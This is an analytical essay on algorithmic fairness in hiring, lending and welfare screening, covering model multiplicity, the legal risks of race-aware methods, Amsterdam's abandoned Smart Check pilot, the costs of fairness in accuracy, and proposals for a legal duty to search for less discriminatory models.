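A developer can train many models in the ordinary way and choose one with a small gap, without using penalties or separate thresholds. The models differ because training involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when a developer can stop searching for a fairer model. The developer decides how much a smaller gap between groups is worth, and stops when the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. The rule addresses the common objection that the search never ends because the next model might always be fairer.

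The returns from trying more models diminish quickly. If every model is an independent draw, the next one has on average a 1 in 61 chance of beating the best of the first 60. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points, the next model can't reduce it by more than 5, so the expected gain is at most about 0.08 points. The paper's rule is more cautious, because a developer who checks after every model might otherwise stop when the results so far happen to be misleading.

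Hays and colleagues tested three types of model on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between models trained in the same way, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The researchers trained about four million models for the final experiments, for an estimated $165 in computing.

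These results probably overstate what a large lender could gain. The researchers trained models on samples of 3,000 people, and lenders may have records of millions, which should make repeatedly trained models more alike. Chance also partly explains why one model has the smallest gap in a test, so that model's gap will tend to be larger among new applicants.

Lenders also have to consider many groups at once, which one engineer described to Black and colleagues as a "2 by 7 matrix". A model that narrows the gap for one group may widen it for another.

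### Is training with the attribute legal?

US courts have not settled whether using race to build a model counts as disparate treatment if the model never receives an applicant's race. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considers an employer that includes race in a promotion model to offset the disparate impact a race-blind model would have, and concludes that the answers "are not clear".

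Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, think courts would probably treat many fairness methods as affirmative action. In college admissions cases, courts had increasingly required schools to consider each applicant individually and had rejected numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. A penalty on the racial gap is hard to reconcile with these rulings, since λ sets how much race matters in training. The Supreme Court's 2023 admissions decision has increased the legal risk. Ho and Xiang suggest relying instead on government contracting cases, in which courts have allowed numerical racial remedies for an organization's own past discrimination.

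Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that a model depends on its developers' choices even before anyone considers race. Developers choose the target, the data and the inputs, and a different set of reasonable choices would have favored different people. If the original model was biased against Black people, White applicants had no right to the advantage it gave them. Kim therefore objects to defending all race-aware corrections as affirmative action. That defense assumes that the original model was neutral and that any change takes something away from White people, so it requires a much stronger justification.

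Kim's argument is strongest for fixing a faulty target or unrepresentative data. It is weaker for a penalty that narrows gaps in selection rates regardless of their cause, because some people then lose out for reasons unrelated to any error in the model.

Hiding the protected attribute when a decision is made may not provide much legal protection. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the other inputs fully reveal sex, a model can reconstruct it and make the same decisions as if it had been given sex directly. They consider such a model no less suspect than one that uses sex openly. Separate thresholds for each group, which they prefer on other grounds, carry the most obvious legal risk because an applicant's group directly affects the decision.

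Searching among finished models is probably safer, and some lenders' lawyers have approved it. But under the Justice Department's 2026 memo on employment, even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed the effects test, under which it mattered whether a less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet the lender's needs, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Lenders therefore have less legal reason to look for a fairer model, and using race to find one is still risky.

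### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build fairness into Smart Check, a model that helped decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes journalists' eight-month analysis of the model, conducted with the city's cooperation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

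The model had 15 inputs, none of them a protected attribute. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists inputs such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which staff then reviewed. It never rejected anyone by itself. An investigation could still be stressful, because officials could demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

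The model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label based on past investigations. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so the model could have learned the prejudices of earlier caseworkers.

The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model gave these results.

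| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, and 70% more likely according to the false positive rate (third row). The city's measure shows a smaller gap because it divides by all applicants, and a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had files that needed no investigation (40%, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants). The last row shows a gap in the opposite direction, as expected from the impossibility results.

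Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag them as applicants with a Western nationality. It was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. The caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, but non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications labeled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite for the other applications. On applications from 2021 and 2022, this almost eliminated the difference in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. But the reweighting increased the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

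From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and its nationality bias had reversed, so it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations also rose, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was abandoning the project.

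The case shows that a correction can work on one set of applications and fail on the next, even when a city tests carefully and publishes its methods. Running a trial with fairness checks was still useful, because the city found the problem within months and stopped.

Reweighting may not have caused the reversal. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, and nobody ran the original model alongside the new one for comparison. The training data was also unrepresentative. More than half of its cases were labeled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. This probably made the scores too high. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse Reports thinks it would not have fixed the new bias so easily.

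Every figure depends on subjective labels, because a "wrongly flagged" applicant is one whom staff judged not worth investigating. If different staff made those judgments in 2023, or staff applied a different standard, that could explain some of the apparent change. The journalists also received only totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. A single failed pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether fairness methods work in general.

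### Measured costs in accuracy

Several studies have found that a substantial reduction in disparity costs little accuracy.

| Study | Change | Effect on disparity | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hays and colleagues | Choosing the fairest of many models | Gap often varies by about 20 points between models | Usually minimal; about 5% in the worst case |
| Samad and colleagues | Training mortgage models to treat groups' scores more alike | Racial disparities in approval down 13%; borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants down 20% | None reported |
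| Lipton and colleagues | Separate thresholds for admissions | Impact ratio up from 0.71 to about 1 | Less than 1% below the blind method |

The mortgage result comes from the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns for fair lending and has an interest in showing that it is affordable.

The costs are low partly because the first changes affect close calls. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a 20% risk of default. If the profit on a repaid loan is 1, its expected profit on an applicant with risk r is 1 − 5r. Approving someone with a 22% risk costs it, on average, a tenth of the profit on a repaid loan, while approving someone with a 40% risk costs it the full profit on one. Narrowing a gap therefore costs little at first and more as the lender moves further from its threshold.

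When many models are about equally accurate, which is called model multiplicity, a developer can choose the fairest one and give up little accuracy. The measured loss of accuracy may also be misleading because the records used for testing may be biased. A model that departs from prejudiced decisions will look less accurate when a developer tests it against those same decisions, even if it is better at finding good candidates.

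*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies the second of these points to COMPAS, arguing that a fairer model with no loss of performance almost always exists. That claim is too strong as a general rule. When Lipton and colleagues predicted income, separate thresholds at the same accuracy raised the impact ratio only to 0.53, so closing the rest of the gap would have reduced accuracy. For COMPAS, a fairer model might reduce the difference in error rates, but the impossibility results would still apply.

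Lower accuracy also harms different people in different systems. A less accurate loan model reduces the lender's profits, while a less accurate bail model can lead a court to release more people who go on to commit crimes, or to detain more people who would not have committed any.

Lenders may also treat trivial drops in a model's performance as meaningful. One specialist told Black and colleagues that modelers would consider a change of 0.000001 in a model's ranking score meaningful. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can easily change the score by more than that.

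## Should fairness be a design requirement?

If developers can often narrow a gap between groups while losing little accuracy, a government could reasonably require them to do so. But people who want fairness to be a requirement may be asking for any of three things, and an argument that works against one often fails against another.

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applicants. It passes 200 of 400 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.60. With some effort, the developer could find a second version that predicts job performance equally well and passes 200 White and 36 Black applicants. Ten of the White applicants who pass the first version fail the second, and ten other White applicants pass instead.

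| Requirement | What the employer must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test and document | Measure the gap and record it | The employer may keep the first version, with a ratio of 0.60 |
| Adopt a less discriminatory alternative that costs little | Look for other versions and switch to the second | The ratio rises to 0.72 |
| Keep the ratio above a limit, say 0.8 | Change the results until they comply | Neither version is good enough |

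The employer could raise the ratio from 0.72 to 0.8 by passing four more Black applicants. It could also fail 20 more White applicants, which would help nobody, or advertise less to Black job seekers who are likely to fail. If 20 of them never applied, 36 of 80 Black applicants would pass and the ratio would rise to 0.9, even though the number of Black applicants who passed would be the same.

The four-fifths rule in US hiring is not a limit of this kind. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) points out that the rule is only the first step in a disparate impact case.

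### Why require anything?

Employers already have a reason not to reject good applicants. But they rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so they may not notice their mistakes. The applicants don't notice either, because each learns only that she didn't get the job. Burrows (2026), who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from 2021 to 2025, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that tools with no proven link to job performance reject capable people "quietly and at scale". Pymetrics screened about four million applications for 156 employers, far more than a single prejudiced recruiter could.

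The usual legal defense also works especially well for models. Barocas and Selbst (2016) observe in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that an employer can generally justify a selection method by showing that it predicts performance, and these models are designed to find predictive patterns. If supervisors give Black staff unfairly low ratings, a model that predicts those ratings will appear valid. The discrimination is also almost always unintentional, which makes it hard to trace or to explain to a court.

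Small biases may grow if nobody catches them. Bian and You cite research in which people absorbed a system's biases by working with it, and more strongly than they absorbed biases from other people.

Models are easier to examine than recruiters. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, note that human decisions are often so ambiguous that courts can't tell whether anyone discriminated. An auditor can rerun a model on thousands of files, but can't replay a recruiter's past decisions. This only works if the employer has kept the model and the data, which is a good reason to require employers to keep them.

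Developers also have reason to act early. Before release, they can compare several targets or sets of inputs fairly easily. Once the product is in use, employers have organized their hiring around it, and the people it wrongly rejected have gone elsewhere.

### A duty to search

A test result helps applicants only if someone acts on it. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) objects that most proposals for audits and impact assessments require only documentation. It argues that companies using predictive models in employment, credit or housing should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory version, and adopt it if they find one.

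The argument for a fairness requirement starts from model multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate at the same task. One of them is likely to have a smaller gap between groups. Developers already train and compare many versions to find the most accurate, so comparing the gaps as well adds little work. A rejected applicant who sues has neither the data nor the software to make that comparison, yet US courts have usually left it to the applicant to identify an alternative. Under the proposal, an employer defending a gap would have to show that it had looked for an alternative.

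A developer may be unable to find a fairer model with the available data, even if one exists in theory. Black, Koepke and colleagues think some improvement is almost always possible, but accept that developers may not find a large one, particularly if the original model makes few errors. They also want developers to check that any improvement persists on new data.

A company would need four procedures to meet the duty:

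- collecting or estimating people's protected attributes
- measuring disparities before and after release
- searching for alternatives and recording why it stopped
- deciding when to adopt an alternative, and putting it into use

How hard the company had to look would depend on its resources, the size of the gap and what its competitors do. It would have to make any improvement that pays for itself, such as collecting an extra input that raises accuracy enough to cover the cost. It could not use the money it had already spent on a model as a reason not to change it.

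It is difficult to decide when two models are equally good. The lending company Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than White ones, then tried different combinations of inputs and training settings. Because measurements of performance are uncertain, the monitor accepted alternatives that performed within the margin of error around the original's performance. Several alternatives met this standard and had smaller racial gaps in approvals.

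Upstart rejected the monitor's approach, saying the proposed alternative "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The process had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already found that degree of uncertainty acceptable. But a model can be slightly worse than another and still fall within the margin of error, so a lender that accepted a small loss at every update could end up with a much worse model. Testing both versions on the same applicants would help, because unusual cases would affect both results. Someone would still have to decide how much loss is too much. If companies decide for themselves, they can rule out every alternative, so Black, Koepke and colleagues say that courts and regulators should not simply defer to them.

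By late 2024, several federal and state regulators had told companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction.

### Equal treatment and quotas

Many opponents think it is wrong for an employer to act on racial totals at all. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on President Trump's order against disparate-impact liability says that such liability violates equal treatment because it requires people to rebalance outcomes along racial lines. The Justice Department raised the same worry about quotas in its memo on employment.

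One of the ten White applicants who pass only the first version could object that nothing in his file changed, and that he lost his chance at the job because the employer counted the results by race and chose a different model.

A good reply is that he had no right to the first version. The two versions predict performance equally well, and the developer might easily have trained the second one first. Switching to the first version would then have taken away ten other White applicants' chance. Black, Koepke and colleagues add that choosing between models doesn't involve deciding about any individual based on race. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on college admissions concerned schools that gave individual applicants an advantage because of their race. Black, Koepke and colleagues accept that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns.

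Burrows answers the worry about quotas by pointing out that the law protects workers of every race and forbids only unjustified disparate impact. An employer can keep a requirement that is truly related to the job if no alternative is less discriminatory.

These replies don't fully answer the objection, since race is still the reason the employer chose the second version. Someone who believes that racial totals should never influence a decision can consistently oppose that choice, but has to accept that Black applicants may lose out because of which version the developer happened to train first.

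A numerical limit is much harder to defend against this objection. Once the employer has searched the equally good models and found none above 0.72, it can't reach 0.8 by choosing among them. It has to change the results some other way, most directly by setting a lower threshold for Black applicants, which is close to what most people mean by a quota.

Testing is much easier to defend, because it doesn't change anyone's score. People who want race-blind decisions also have a reason to support it, since without a test they can't tell whether a model's other inputs are serving as proxies for race. They may still fear that recording a gap between racial groups will put pressure on the employer to close it, but that is an objection to how courts or regulators use the results.

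### Should fairness be left to the decision rule?

Another objection is that prediction and decision-making are separate tasks. The model should estimate as accurately as possible how well each person would perform. The employer or legislature can then decide openly how much to value equality, for example by setting different thresholds, as the study of college admissions recommended. A developer who alters the scores to narrow a gap hides that choice and makes the scores less useful to anyone who needs an accurate prediction.

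This is a strong argument against forcing a model to produce equal results, which can lead the model to reward irrelevant traits such as long hair. It is weaker against the duty to search, because the second version of the hiring model predicts just as well as the first. There is also no neutral prediction to protect, because somebody had to decide whether the model should predict sales, supervisors' ratings or how long people stay, and each choice favors different applicants.

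An employer that leaves fairness to the decision rule may also have no legally safe way to act. In the United States, setting separate thresholds for each race carries more legal risk than choosing a different model.

The objection does show that a developer who compares only overall accuracy and selection rates could choose a version that passes more Black applicants but is worse at identifying which of them are capable. The second version should therefore have to predict as well as the first for Black applicants, for White applicants, and overall.

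### Equality that helps nobody

Meeting the limit by failing 20 more White applicants would be leveling down, which means reducing inequality by making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods often do this.

They give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose it identifies 80 of 100 future cancers among White patients and 60 of 100 among Black patients. The hospital can flag more borderline Black patients so that the model finds 70 of their cancers, but this means extra scans for healthy people. If the hospital can't handle any more false alarms, it can still close the gap by flagging fewer White patients, until the model finds only 70 of their cancers too. This makes the two rates equal, but the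 model then misses ten more cancers among White patients without helping any Black patients.

A rule that requires equal detection rates across groups doesn't specify how high those rates should be, so a model that missed every cancer would comply. Developers therefore look for the most accurate model that has equal rates. The changes that reduce accuracy least are to borderline cases in both groups, so the method raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until they meet.

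Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. They reported that the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse. A developer who looked only at the size of the gap would not have noticed this. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the average share of true cases found in every group.

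One proposal is to set a minimum rate for each group instead of a maximum gap between groups. For example, a hospital might have to find at least 75% of cancers in every group, so missing more cancers among White patients would not help it meet the requirement. On income data, raising the minimum share of positive predictions increased the share of women who received them until it matched the share of men, which stayed the same. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary methods for equalizing the rates. In a hospital, someone would also have to pay for the extra scans.

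If recruiters can interview only 236 people, passing four more Black applicants means passing four fewer White ones. This isn't leveling down, because the four Black applicants benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a disadvantaged group's gain may justify another group's loss when a good is scarce, particularly if the loss removes an unfair advantage. Their example is a college that admits only people with degrees from all-male schools.

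They also consider equality measures useful for diagnosing a problem, so their argument is no reason to stop testing, but it affects how legislators should define a less discriminatory alternative. If the definition requires only a smaller gap in selection rates, a third version that passed 160 White applicants and the original 30 Black applicants would qualify, with a ratio of 0.75. A better rule would also require the alternative to help some of the disadvantaged people.

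### The people around the model

A fair model doesn't guarantee a fair decision. Suppose a screening model passes half of the applicants from each group, but of those who pass, recruiters interview 80% of the White applicants and 40% of the Black applicants. Overall, 40% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants get an interview. The developer can truthfully report an impact ratio of 1 for the model, even though the ratio for interviews is 0.5.

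Selbst and colleagues describe the same problem in courts. A developer might guarantee that a risk tool's categories will keep racial disparity below a certain level, but judges follow only some of its recommendations and may be biased about which ones. A score for the risk of reoffending may also change what judges care about, leading them to give more weight to preventing crime than to rehabilitation, for which they have no score.

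They also warn against treating fairness as something developers can build into software and sell anywhere. A model that works well for one employer may treat groups differently at another, where different people apply and recruiters use the results in their own way.

This is a serious objection to certifying software as fair, or to setting a limit that applies only to its output. It is better read as a reason to test the whole process than to skip testing. Auditors of the Dutch student grant system measured the effects of both the algorithm and staff decisions, and found that staff decisions widened the gap more than the algorithm did. The model still matters, because a recruiter can't correct a mistake about an applicant whose file she never sees.

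### Systems that nobody should build

Requiring a system to be fair seems to assume that someone should build it. Selbst and colleagues say that developers who start with a technology and gradually add its social context never get the chance to ask whether it should exist. In a 2019 satire cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin set out to improve an algorithmic system for turning elderly people into nutritious slurry. Such a system would be monstrous even if it chose its victims at equal rates from every race and sex.

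Critics also worry that an audit can make a bad system look respectable. A company that passes can present objections as technical questions that the auditors have already settled. This concern is realistic because an audit may cover very little. The one pymetrics passed did not examine whether the company's games predict job performance.

Most supporters of a fairness requirement would agree that some systems should not exist. Black, Koepke and colleagues say that the possibility of finding a fairer model doesn't justify using a fundamentally flawed one, and that the best alternative to an algorithm may not be another algorithm. Tests can also give critics evidence. Amsterdam, for example, abandoned its welfare model after measuring its results in a pilot.

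The decision to build a model should also depend on what would happen without it. An employer with 500 applicants still has to choose among them, and recruiters may be just as biased as a model and harder to check. But a city that drops a model for choosing welfare investigations can also investigate fewer people. The case for not building a system is therefore stronger when the activity itself is optional or harmful.

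For a hiring screen, the employer should first establish that the model measures something the job requires. According to Burrows, US civil rights law has always required this of any screening device. If the model doesn't, the employer should stop using it, no matter how small the gap between groups is. If an audit requirement never led employers to drop such models, the critics would be right.

### What each side has to defend

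Supporters of a duty to test the hiring screen have the easiest case to make. They need to show that someone with the power to act will look at the results, and that testing is worth the expense and the privacy risk of recording applicants' race. New York's experience suggests that they shouldn't assume the first. Opponents have to argue that the employer is better off not knowing that the screen passes 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants.

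Supporters of a duty to adopt the second version must also show that the developer could have found it with reasonable effort and that it will predict new applicants' performance as well as the first does. They must defend choosing a model partly for its racial results, too. Opponents can dispute any of these points, but accuracy is the easiest to settle because both sides can test it. If the second version is as accurate, opponents must explain why the employer should reject six more Black applicants for no benefit to itself. Most can answer only that the employer should never consider racial totals.

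Supporters of a fixed limit must defend the much stronger claim that a ratio of 0.72 is unacceptable even after a thorough search has found nothing better. Selbst and colleagues describe two assumptions researchers make about data. The first is that it reflects the relevant facts closely enough, and the second is that the groups are broadly alike in their ability to do the task. A limit makes most sense under the second assumption. Without it, supporters have to argue that real differences in qualifications should not affect who gets the job, perhaps because past injustice caused them. Opponents usually rely on the first assumption, which fails if the supervisors who rated past employees were prejudiced.

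Neither assumption is true of every job, so a single limit for all jobs is hard to justify. A number is easier to defend as a trigger for further work. An employer with a ratio of 0.72 could be required to search harder and explain the remaining gap, but not to fail 20 more White applicants to close it.
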